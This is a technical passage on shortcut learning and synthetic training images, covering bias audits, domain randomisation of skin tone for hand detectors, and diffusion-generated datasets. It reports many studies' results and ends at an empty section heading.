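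*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that automates much of the check. It gives each recorded attribute two scores, utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance, much like the 0.18 bits in the worked table. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut, because a model can't use a cue it can't extract from the image. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two measures and found nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the trained models.

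If most fists in a dataset are dark, a network could appear to detect skin tone when it is only recognising fists. Where the label affects what the image looks like, the tool therefore measures detectability by training a separate network on each class. This fails when a synthetic dataset has only dark fists and only light palms, because each network is trained on a single skin tone and can't learn to tell tones apart. The developer would first have to render some light fists and dark palms.

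Drenkow and colleagues ran the tool on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could detect skin colour from the images fairly well, but skin colour carried no information about the label, so using it as a shortcut would help little on this dataset. The year and the image size ranked highest as possible shortcuts. All images had been resized to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred their original size from other traces. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size is a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic.

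A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers estimated how much damage a cue could do. They added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images and varied how closely it correlated with the label. They trained a classifier on each version and tested it on images where the mark indicated the wrong label. At the utility values found in ISIC, this reduced AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, by about 0.2. A cue would rarely be completely reversed in real use, so this figure is an approximate upper bound.

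An attribute with high scores may be a real sign of disease, which should be both informative and visible, or a flaw such as a clinic's watermark. The tool cannot distinguish between them, so someone who knows the task has to decide. This is easier if the developer wrote down the intended concept at the start.

### Factors nobody listed

The audit of ISIC 2019 did not score frames, rulers or pen marks because the dataset's files do not record them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues could count these artefacts in pictures from the same archive only because someone had checked thousands of images and marked each artefact by hand. Even if every recorded factor gets a low score, an unrecorded one may still give away the label.

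A developer can search for cues without listing them in advance by removing the intended concept from the images and testing whether the label is still predictable. Mikołajczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers did relatively well on skin-lesion photographs even after researchers had removed the lesion. For fists and palms, the developer could cover every hand with a grey box and train a small network on what remains. If the network does better than guessing, something outside the box predicts the gesture. The boxes must all be the same size, because a box fitted to the hand would be larger for an open palm than for a fist. Their position can also give away the label, so the developer should check it separately. This test cannot find cues on the hand itself, such as skin colour, a ring or a seam in the 3D model, because the box covers them.

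## Varying skin colour and other features in rendered images

If a check shows that skin tone predicts the label, a developer who renders the images can change the script to remove the correlation. Domain randomisation generalises this fix by drawing the nuisance factors at random for each image, so that none of them predicts the label. A script can randomise every factor it controls, including those nobody suspected, so this also removes some cues that the check missed.

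### Drawing the scene before the label

The list of nuisance factors from the check shows what to vary. It includes gloves only if the detector should find gloved hands.

Each factor then needs a range of values. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate objects on a table for a robot. They let surfaces have any colour, because the network had to work without relying on the colour of the objects. But they knew roughly where the real camera would stand, so they kept the virtual one within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around that position. They varied its field of view by at most 5%.

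The script must draw these values without regard to the label. An easy way to do this is to decide last whether the image contains a hand. The script picks a room, lamps, a camera position and a surface material, and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the script places a hand with that material in the scene. Otherwise, it places another object of about the same size there, with the same material. Some images will look odd, such as one of a spoon that looks like skin, but a model can't use the colour to guess the label.

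Developers can easily forget the images without hands. In the constructed example from the first section, 5,000 renders showed a light-skinned hand and 5,000 showed scenes with nothing of that colour. The table shows how the rule "skin colour means hand" scores in training as the developer adds variety:

| Training images | Correct with hands | Correct without hands | Score of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
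| Original renders | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Half the hands darker or gloved | 2,500 | 5,000 | 75% |
| Also skin-coloured objects in a quarter of the hand-free images | 2,500 | 3,750 | 62.5% |
| Such objects in half of the hand-free images | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |

In the second row, everything skin-coloured is still a hand, so nothing in training discourages the model from mistaking a wooden table for one. In the third row, the colour rule scores 62.5%, the same as on the real images in the first section. It now makes these errors on the training images, where the shape rule still scores 100%, so a model would do better in training by using shape instead of colour. The last row is the only one in which colour carries no information about the label.

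We can estimate how strong this reason is with the compression account from the first section. With the original renders, an ideal learner would never have switched to the shape rule, however many images it saw. In the third row, knowing the colour leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about each image's label, and the shape rule removes all of it. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe (the same invented figure as before), the learner switches after about 10,500 images.

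Hand-free images also need backgrounds that contain no hands. In *Learning to Train with Synthetic Humans*, Hoffmann, Tzionas and colleagues (2019) used photographs as backgrounds for rendered people. They discarded every photograph in which a detector found a person, because they had no labels for those people.

### How many counterexamples are enough

The two-feature model from the first section, with colour values of ±2 and shape values of ±1, shows how the fraction of counterexamples affects training. Shape still always matches the label, but colour now has the wrong sign in a fraction q of the images.

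Both weights start at zero, where every image pushes equally hard. An image pushes the colour weight up by 2 units if its colour matches the label and down by 2 if it conflicts. If a fraction q of the images conflict, the average push on the colour weight is 2(1 − q) − 2q = 2(1 − 2q). Every image pushes the shape weight up by 1 unit.

After the first step, the colour weight u is 2(1 − 2q) times the shape weight v. A conflicting image with a hand has the score v − 2u, which equals v × (1 − 4(1 − 2q)). This is positive only if 1 − 2q is less than a quarter, so q must exceed 37.5%. With fewer counterexamples, the model at first gets all of them wrong. The threshold rises with the size of the colour feature, to 44.4% if colour is three times as large as shape.

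The varied renders in the third row of the table above have a q of exactly 37.5%. A conflicting image then scores zero after the first step and is on the right side from the second step on. With fewer counterexamples, the model also gets there, but more slowly. These are approximate results for the step size of 0.1 used before:

| Share of conflicting images (q) | First push towards colour (shape = 1) | Steps until conflicting images are correct | Colour weight in the long run |
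|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | 1,400 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 90 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.13 |

When colour and shape disagree in 1% of the training images, the model follows colour in those images for more than a thousand steps while classifying the other 99% correctly. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could stop training too soon.

The colour weight u settles at ¼ ln((1 − q)/q), where the pushes from matching and conflicting images balance, and never returns to zero. The shape weight v keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the influence of colour relative to shape shrinks slowly towards zero. In the limit, the model reaches the largest-margin solution, which ignores colour for any q above zero. If every image needs a margin of at least 1, matching images require v + 2u ≥ 1 and conflicting ones require v − 2u ≥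 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are u = 0 and v = 1.

This favourable limit depends on having only two features. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, which had 300 inputs, the model memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. A theorem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes when the largest-margin solution does this. It compares the smallest weights that can do each of two tasks without using the shortcut feature. The first task is to give the exceptions a full margin and keep the other images on the right side of the decision boundary. The second is to give every image a full margin. If the first task takes much smaller weights than the second, the solution must rely heavily on the shortcut, which the paper calls a geometric skew. If both take weights of about the same size, the solution must rely little on the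 shortcut.

In the two-feature model, both take a shape weight of 1, so there is no geometric skew. The delay in the table comes from the proportions in the data and is an example of statistical skew. A large network has both kinds of skew, because it can memorise a few exceptions and it also learns colour first. More counterexamples help with both, since they weaken the initial push towards colour and are harder to memorise one by one. Someone collecting photographs may have to settle for 5% counterexamples, but a developer with a rendering script can produce 50% with little extra work.

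### Random colours on a tabletop

An early test of domain randomisation came from robotics. Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, on a table from a single camera image. They did not try to make the rendered images realistic, and gave each surface a plain colour, a gradient or a checkerboard pattern at random. They also varied the lamps, the camera, the positions of the objects and the number of other objects on the table, from none to ten. Because the target's colour was random, the networks could identify it only by its size and shape.

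The networks located the shapes with an average error of about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on rendered images. A robot that used two of the most reliable networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts, even with objects of the same colour close by.

With 10,000 training images, the error on real pictures rose considerably when the script drew from fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 training images worked about as well as 10,000. Each set of textures came with its own lighting, so the experiment does not separate the effects of texture and lighting.

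Tobin and colleagues also left out one kind of variation at a time. These are the average errors on real images, in centimetres:

| Training images | Target alone | With other objects | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Networks trained without other objects in the images located a lone target almost as well as those trained with them, but failed when something else was on the table. This would be expected if they had learned to locate whatever was on the table, which works when the target is always alone. Giving the target random colours could not have prevented this. The training images had to include other objects, just as a hand detector's training images need to include skin-coloured objects that are not hands.

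*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) later tested these choices on a similar task, locating a cube in 250 real images. Detailed textures from a library of materials gave lower errors than procedurally generated patterns, so simple random patterns may not be the best choice, though they were enough for Tobin and colleagues. Random lighting did not improve the result, and the width of the lighting ranges made little difference. A network trained only on varied renders did better than one trained on a limited number of real images.

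### A coin at the end of the level

The computer game CoinRun shows more clearly how much variation it takes to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Researchers train an agent, a program that chooses the character's moves, by rewarding it when it reaches the coin. By default, the coin is always at the right end, so an agent that learns to run to the right end earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin. The coin's position plays the same role as skin colour in the hand detector.

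*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents often missed the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers then trained new agents, varying how often the coin's position was random during training. The more often it was random, the less likely the agents were to run past the coin.

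The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because a character running to the right picks up many coins in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

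*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with different ranges for the coin's position. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level. The training range only had to separate the coin from the end of the level often enough for the two rules to earn different rewards, and did not have to cover every position in the test.

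Applying this to skin colour requires care. A coin looks the same wherever it is, but in a dim room a dark hand looks quite different from a light one. A few medium tones might be enough to stop the model from relying on one colour to identify hands, but they would not show it what dark hands look like in poor light.

### Skin textures in hand and skin datasets

Several teams have built synthetic datasets with varied skin. Most of those that show hands are for pose estimation, in which a network predicts the positions of the finger joints. Every image contains a hand, so the network can't use skin colour to tell whether one is present, but it can still use it to decide which pixels belong to the hand.

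In *Hi5*, Hasan, Ozel and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from two purchased hand models, one male and one female. Each model came with only two skin textures, one pale and one darker, but the dataset has six skin tones, with individual typology angles (ITA) of −80, −30, 10, 28, 41 and 55 degrees and equal numbers of images for each tone. Its 583,000 images show 44 basic gestures and many positions between them, with backgrounds and lighting from 111 real environments.

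They then trained a network on either these renders or OneHand10K, a set of 10,000 real images, and tested it on real hands of four skin tones. The network trained on real images had an average error of 29.4 pixels on dark hands and 21.8 on very fair ones. The network trained on renders had errors of 25.8 and 23.3, which reduced the difference from 7.6 pixels to 2.5. On a second measure, which averages the share of correct joints over many error limits, the network trained on renders did worse than the other for all four tones, though the difference between tones was again smaller.

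This is weak evidence that varying skin colour helps. Hasan and colleagues had no hand-made labels for these images, so they used the predictions of MediaPipe, another hand-tracking program, as the correct answers. If MediaPipe is less accurate on dark hands, its mistakes distort the comparison. The two training sets also differed in size, poses and backgrounds. Isolating the effect of skin tone would require training a network on the same renders with a single tone.

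*RenderIH* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used 30 skin textures for a million images of two hands touching, and shifted their brightness and contrast at random. Textures, backgrounds, poses and camera positions were drawn independently. A network trained on 40,000 RenderIH images had an error of 32.8 mm on a separate set of real images, compared with 56.9 mm after training on the same number from Ego3d, an older synthetic dataset with a single skin texture. Ego3d also has random and often impossible poses, so the texture may again not be the cause. Training on all million RenderIH images, without real ones, still gave an error of 22.1 mm on that test, while training on a large set of real images gave 11.4 mm.

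*S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) computes the colour of skin from what is in it, instead of using a texture, which is a fixed picture wrapped around a 3D model. The program, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, builds layers of skin with blood vessels, hair and a growing lesion, then simulates how light of different wavelengths passes through them. Raising the fraction of melanosomes, the particles that contain the pigment, makes the skin darker. The amount of blood, the hair and the shape of the lesion have separate settings.

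Kim and colleagues used the program to test networks that mark the outline of a lesion. Networks trained on real photographs scored lower on renders with a higher melanosome fraction, just as they scored lower on real photographs of darker skin. Adding rendered images to the real training images improved performance on darker skin. Networks trained only on renders did worse than those trained on real photographs. The researchers trained one network per experiment, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

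### What separates rendered hands from real ones

None of these datasets shows how much each factor contributes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Analyzing the Synthetic-to-Real Domain Gap in 3D Hand Pose Estimation* by changing one component of the images at a time. They rendered hands in the poses from two real datasets, FreiHAND and Dex-YCB, using 669 environments and skin mixed from 38 scanned textures. They also cut forearms and handheld objects out of the real photographs and pasted them into the renders.

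They also altered the frequency content of the training images. An image can be split into patterns from coarse to fine, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). For patterns of every size, strength varied less in the rendered datasets than in the real ones. Randomly changing the strengths while keeping the positions adds the missing variation and preserves the structure of the hand.

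The table shows the average error on real images in centimetres, after aligning the predicted hand with the correct one:

| Training images | FreiHAND | Dex-YCB |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All components | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| No forearm | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| No change to pattern strengths | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| No held objects | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Forearm and objects filled with plain colour | 1.04 | 0.92 |

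With all components, the network trained on renders came very close to one trained on real images. However, this network was the weakest of the five tested on FreiHAND. The best one had an error of 0.65 cm after training on real images and 0.77 cm after training on renders. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stronger networks adapt more closely to the peculiarities of rendered images. The renders also used poses, forearms and objects from real data, so they were not purely synthetic.

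The forearm result is an example of a colour shortcut. A network trained on hands without arms tended to mistake part of the arm for the wrist, especially when the arm filled much of the picture. In the training images, the skin-coloured area always ended at the wrist, so its edge showed where the wrist was. On a real arm, the same colour continues past the wrist. More skin tones would not have helped, because hand and arm match in every tone. The network needed training images with arms, and crude arms were nearly good enough, such as the flat patch in the average colour of the hand used in the last row of the table.

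The researchers rendered about 260,000 images with 5%, 25%, 50% or all of the skin textures and background environments. The error fell as variety increased but levelled off at 50%, which is around 300 environments. They varied skin and backgrounds together, so the result does not show how many skin textures are enough. It also does not show whether errors on dark hands had levelled off, because the error is an average over all the test images.

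The largest single effect in the study came from how the joints were labelled rather than how the images looked. The 3D hand model places its joints in slightly different positions from the labels of the real dataset, and training on the model's joints without converting them raised the error from 1.02 to 1.28 cm. A synthetic-to-real gap can therefore come from differently defined labels, and a developer should rule this out before rendering more skin tones.

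### Taking colour out of the input

A developer can also remove colour from the images before the network receives them, rather than making it uninformative. This works even when the dataset contains no counterexamples to the correlation. Every new image has to go through the same conversion when the network is in use.

In *Learning to Segment Human Body Parts with Synthetically Trained Deep Convolutional Networks*, Saviolo, Bonotto and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark which pixels show a bare arm or leg. They rendered 11,200 images from 14 limb models in shades of grey, with random textures, lamps and backgrounds. They then replaced each image with three versions of it: an edge map, in which a separate network marks how likely each pixel is to lie on an outline, and two copies of the grey image with local contrast evened out to different degrees.

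They tested the network on 96 real images of arms, taken in one office under three lighting conditions. The scores are the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Input to the network | Bright | Medium | Dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 0.808 | 0.734 | 0.499 |
| Edge map only | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.849 |
| Edge map and grey image | 0.936 | 0.951 | 0.836 |
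| Edge map and evened-out images | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.892 |

The first row shows that random lamps and textures had not made the network robust to dim light. The edge map accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the plain grey image to the edge map slightly lowered the score in dim light, which suggests that the network again used brightness to some extent when it could.

The experiment does not measure the effect of removing colour, because the images in the first row were already grey. Only 16 images were dim. Saviolo and colleagues also chose their network by its scores on the same 96 images, so its success may partly reflect that choice.

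Converting an image to grey discards the yellowness of the skin but keeps its lightness, which is one of the two values in the ITA formula. If all fists in a dataset are dark and all palms are light, a network could tell them apart almost as easily in grey as in colour. An edge map removes more of the skin colour, but it also removes information that the task may need. A hand in front of a wall of the same shade has faint outlines, and a lesion classifier may need to know whether a spot is red or brown.

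Removing one cue leaves the others in place. If hands are always in the centre of the picture, a network trained without colour may well use position instead. A developer can vary everything the script controls and remove colour only when the task does not need it.

### When variation does harm

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that variety alone may achieve little. Their rendered images had about nine people on average, in many poses, seen from different heights and against many backgrounds. A network trained only on these images scored 13.4 out of 100 at finding body joints in real pictures, while a network trained on real pictures scored 77.7. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the first network had adapted to features of the rendered images. One such feature may be the small number of skin and clothing textures, which they mention as a limit on variety.

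Varying features independently can also produce things that don't exist. When Li and colleagues bent recorded finger joints by random angles, many of the hands passed through each other. Twenty people judged only 33% of these poses natural, compared with 91% of the recorded ones. The researchers then adjusted the poses so that the hands touched without overlapping and the joints stayed within their anatomical limits. They also used a network trained to recognise natural poses to guide the adjustment. After these changes, 81% of the poses were judged natural. If the training images include impossible hands, part of a network's training goes to cases that will never occur, though Li and colleagues did not isolate how much this reduces accuracy.

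If a script randomly chooses the light source and the background photograph separately, it may light a hand from the left in a room where the sun comes from the right. When the hand-free images are untouched photographs, a model can use this mismatch to tell which images contain hands. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both avoided such mismatches by using panoramas that record the light from every direction, so each panorama supplied both the background and the lighting.

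The factors can depend on one another as long as they are jointly independent of the label. A script can choose a kitchen and then a lamp that occurs in kitchens, or choose a glove and leave out the ring. If it does this the same way for images with and without hands, no combination of these factors predicts the label.

Some realistic combinations of features hide the hand. For example, a hand in a black glove may be invisible in an unlit room. If the script labels such an image "hand", the network can fit it only by memorising it or by using some other cue, so varying the features to remove shortcuts ends up encouraging them. The developer can have the script measure how much of the hand is visible and how strongly it stands out, and discard images below a limit. The same limit should apply to the object in a hand-free image, or darkness will become a sign that no hand is present.

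These problems are a reason to choose ranges that match what the camera will record in use. Narrower ranges also leave more images for each situation. Six factors with five values each have 15,625 combinations, more than the 10,000 images in the example. The evidence from the game and the hand poses suggests that full coverage is often unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues reached about 97% of their final performance with 40% of the real poses, and about 80% with 5%.

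A narrow range is risky because the developer may have guessed wrong about how people will use the model. A range of skin tones that covers the company's current customers will be too narrow when it sells the product elsewhere. When a factor could become a shortcut, as skin colour could, varying it too widely usually just wastes some images, while varying it too little can make the model fail again on the hands that were missing. It is therefore reasonable to vary skin and glove colours widely and to keep poses, lighting and camera positions closer to what occurs in use.

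## Getting variety from image generators

A rendering script can randomize each nuisance factor, but a text-to-image model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, often in much the same way each time. As a result, 10,000 generated images of hands can contain far less variety than one would expect from a set that large.

### Why thousands of images look alike

In *Fake it till you make it*, Alahari, Sarivildiz and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, to generate pictures of ImageNet's categories. When the prompt was only the category name, images of the same category tended to look alike, with one large object in the centre. The real photographs showed more settings and often several objects of the same kind. A short prompt can also be ambiguous. For "papillon", the model generated butterflies, but the ImageNet category is a dog breed.

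A rough calculation shows how little it helps to add images from the same prompt. Suppose the prompt determines 1% of the variation in some property, such as brightness, and the rest varies from image to image. For estimating the average brightness in use, n images from one prompt are equivalent to n / (1 + 0.01 × (n − 1)) independent images. That is 91 for 1,000 images and 99 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. Spreading the 10,000 images evenly over 20 unrelated prompts raises the equivalent to about 1,670. Training a classifier is more complicated than estimating an average, but it also benefits little from repeated content.

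The guidance scale can narrow the variety further. A diffusion model removes noise from a picture in steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt).

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. At higher values, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the image follows the prompt more closely.

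This favours typical images. In an idealised version of the process, guidance multiplies the share of each kind of image by p^(w−1) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Here p is the probability that such an image would carry the prompt as its description. Suppose half the images described as "a hand" show a hand on a plain background, and the other half show a hand repairing a bicycle. If the description is twice as likely for a plain image as for a bicycle image, the shares change like this:

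| Guidance scale | Plain background | Repairing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 7.5 | 99% | 1% |

Real generators follow this rule only roughly. Lowering the scale should bring some of the bicycles back, but it also produces more images that don't match the prompt. In a hand detector's dataset, these could include images labelled "hand" that contain no hand.

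Alahari and colleagues used a scale of 7.5 in all their experiments, so their accuracy figures don't show how much a lower scale would have helped. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues, 2026) used scales of 1.5 to 2.5. A developer can generate a few hundred images at each of several scales, count how many show a hand, and choose the lowest scale at which nearly all of them do.

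### What longer prompts added

Alahari and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters by training a classifier from scratch on generated images and testing it on real photographs. They used ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories and about 127,000 training images, and generated the same number of images with each kind of prompt:

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
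| Category name | 43.1% |
| Name and parent category | 46.9% |
| Name and dictionary definition | 47.9% |
| Several different objects of the category | 47.1% |
| Name, parent category and a background | 51.5% |
| All kinds of prompt, ten times as many images | 58.3% |
| Real photographs | 87.4% |

The background prompts combined every category with each of 365 kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a forest, so the scene didn't predict the category, as in domain randomisation. The last generated set combined more images with more kinds of prompt, so its gain isn't due to volume alone. The researchers doubted that even more images from such basic prompts would match the accuracy of real ones.

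Some of the images with unusual backgrounds didn't contain the object at all. Alahari and colleagues regarded such errors as useful randomness, and accuracy did rise. These errors are more dangerous for a hand detector. If the prompt "a hand in a kitchen" produces an empty kitchen that is still labeled as containing a hand, the model learns to treat kitchens as evidence of hands.

Conventional data augmentation also helped a lot. When the prompt was the category name, accuracy was 28.4% with standard augmentation and 43.1% with a stronger version that took several crops of each image. For real photographs, the same change raised accuracy only from 86.6% to 87.4%. The table above uses the stronger version, which had already added considerable variety to the generated images.

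The results also depended on the test. On a set of sketches, the plain category names (29.9%) did slightly better than the background prompts (27.9%), perhaps because short prompts sometimes produced drawings. On a set of difficult photographs, the large generated dataset reached only 13.2%, compared with 25.6% for real training images. But when the researchers kept the trained network's features and trained a new final layer on real images from ten other datasets, the average accuracy was 57.3% for the network first trained on generated images and 58.4% for the one first trained on real images. The network had learned useful features from the generated images, even though they represented the original categories poorly.

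### Prompts, captions, fine-tuning and edits

For the hand detector, a developer could write prompts that combine several skin tones, gloves and rooms, and use the same rooms for the images without hands. Prompts let the developer request rare combinations directly. But the images may not match the prompts, as the test with braided hair showed, so the developer still has to check them for each label and room.

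Captions can provide varied prompts without anyone writing each one by hand. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write captions for *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom" for the category rose. Developers can also use captions of real photographs, which mention objects and places a developer might not think to list. However, these prompts also reproduce correlations in the photographs. If most photographs of gloved hands come from workshops, prompts based on their captions will mostly put gloves in workshops.

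Fine-tuning on real samples helps when the generator can't depict the subject well. DreamBooth, for instance, trains a generator to associate a small set of example images with a new word, which the developer can then use in prompts. However, the generator may reproduce the examples too closely. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) found that DreamBooth produced coherent but very similar pictures of injuries.

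Editing starts from an existing image. A common method adds noise to a photograph and lets the diffusion model remove it under a new prompt. The more noise is added, the more of the photograph the model can change, including things that determine the label. When Geng and colleagues did this to photographs of aircraft, noise strengths of 0.6 and above (on a scale from 0 to 1) could damage details such as the engines and wheels, which distinguish one model of aircraft from another.

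Editing is clearly better than the other methods for removing a known shortcut. If a developer can darken the skin in a picture of a fist without changing the gesture or the room, the new image is a counterexample to the correlation between skin tone and gesture and doesn't add a new correlation. The developer should edit both classes in the same way, because if only the fist images have passed through the generator, a model can learn to recognize fists by the generator's traces.

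### Generated images against retrieved photographs

A generator learns from photographs, so a developer could search those photographs for suitable training images instead of generating new ones. In 2024, Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the dataset it had learned from, LAION-2B, which contains two billion captioned images from the web. They retrieved images whose captions contained a category's name. For abstract categories such as textures, they could also use CLIP to search by similarity. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on either the retrieved or the generated images.

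To measure how useful the resulting features were, they trained a simple classifier on top of each model with the benchmark's own real images. These are the results for recognising types of aircraft:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
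| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

The model trained on generated images needed about 33 times as many images to match the one trained on 15,000 retrieved images, and the two were equal only with the extra classifier. Without it, the model trained on generated images identified 28.9% of aircraft correctly, compared with 39.5% for the model trained on retrieved images.

Of the five tasks, aircraft was the most favourable to generated images. On textures, accuracy rose with up to 110,000 generated images and then fell. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, more generated images made the model worse at naming the categories directly. On all five tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones.

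Generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines, and many images contained small traces of the generator, such as blurred edges. Geng and colleagues separated the effects of these two problems by passing retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion. On aircraft, even weak noise lowered accuracy, so the traces alone do some harm. At a noise strength of 0.5, the altered photographs had strong traces but still showed the right engines. Training on them produced a clearly better model than training on fully generated images, so wrong content accounts for much of the gap between generated images and real photographs.

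Generated images may still help prevent shortcuts, because the comparison by Geng and colleagues measured accuracy and left robustness and fairness to later work. Photographs from the web also contain the web's correlations, and may include too few examples of a rare combination. The researchers suggest generating scenes that are rare or missing in the generator's training data. Retrieval is also impossible when the training data are private. A developer who can search a large photo collection should probably do that first and generate only the missing combinations.

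### Variety and volume since 2025

*CLUE* gives the clearest recent evidence that variety matters more than volume. Park, Chae and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of healthy eardrums and two kinds of ear disease, with one fixed prompt for each of the three classes. They added a network that learns from real images what the prompt doesn't mention and stores it as a list of 1,024 numbers, called a style. The program draws a random style for each new image, and the standard deviation of these numbers controls how much the images differ.

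The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same generator. They trained classifiers on images from each and tested them on real ones, from the same hospital and from a separate public collection. The score is F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The CLUE figures are for the widest range of styles tested:

| Training images | Same hospital | Public collection |
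|---|---|---|
| 2,700 generated, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3% | 54.3% |
| 27,000 generated, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8% | 60.6% |
| 2,700 generated, CLUE | 78.5% | 72.4% |
| 27,000 generated, CLUE | 83.2% | 76.8% |
| 2,700 real | 93.8% | 83.8% |

The classifier trained on 2,700 varied images did better than the one trained on 27,000 less varied ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding images did not consistently improve results. Still, training on even 27,000 varied synthetic images gave worse results than training on 2,700 real ones.

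More variation made the generated images more realistic for one class but less realistic for another. Park and colleagues compared generated and real images using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart the two sets are in the features a network extracts from them. When they raised the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5, the distance fell from 38.3 to 20.2 for perforated eardrums but rose from 1.7 to 10.4 for healthy ones. A single setting can thus make one class less realistic than another, and this difference might help a classifier guess the label, so it helps to check each class separately.

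Zhang and colleagues tested generated images in a harder setting, the recognition of injuries after a disaster. They had 362 photographs of 211 subjects, who were actors with make-up wounds or medical manikins. They expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class with several kinds of generator, and compared the results with AugMix, a conventional method that mixes random alterations of each real image. This table shows the difference from AugMix in percentage points of recall, averaged over the classes in each task:

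| Injury | gpt-image-1.5 | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | DreamBooth | Edited photographs | Edited photographs with DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | −15.2 | −4.6 | −8.2 | −9.0 | +1.2 |
| Head | −7.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +8.0 | +9.3 |
| Torso | −23.1 | −4.6 | −2.8 | +7.8 | +8.9 |
| Arms | −26.9 | −5.1 | −2.6 | −9.7 | −0.9 |
| Legs | +4.7 | −9.5 | +2.3 | +21.8 | +2.7 |

None of these methods beat AugMix on every task, but editing combined with DreamBooth came close. The differences are uncertain because only about 30% of the subjects were available for testing. The results also depend on the classifier. With a different one, images from gpt-image-1.5, a commercial OpenAI model, gave the best result for bleeding.

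To find out why, Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 good images from each of several methods and ran them through classifiers trained on real photographs. The classifiers recognised the injuries in these images more reliably than in comparable real photographs, with recall between 11% and 45% higher depending on the method. Many generated wounds were unusually clean, well lit and easy to see. Such images add little new information for training, and they lack the dirt and awkward camera angles that make real cases hard.

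Generated images are still attractive because they are quick to produce. Four hours of staging and photographing injuries yielded 8 to 16 usable images, while each generator that ran locally produced at least 2,000 per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers repeated the test on photographs of welds, starting with 500 real images per class. The generated datasets gave recalls of 75% to 78%, about the same as 2,000 real images per class (77.5%), but conventional augmentation with AugMix gave 80.5%. Developers should therefore compare generated images with good conventional augmentation as well as with no augmentation.

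### How many generated images to add

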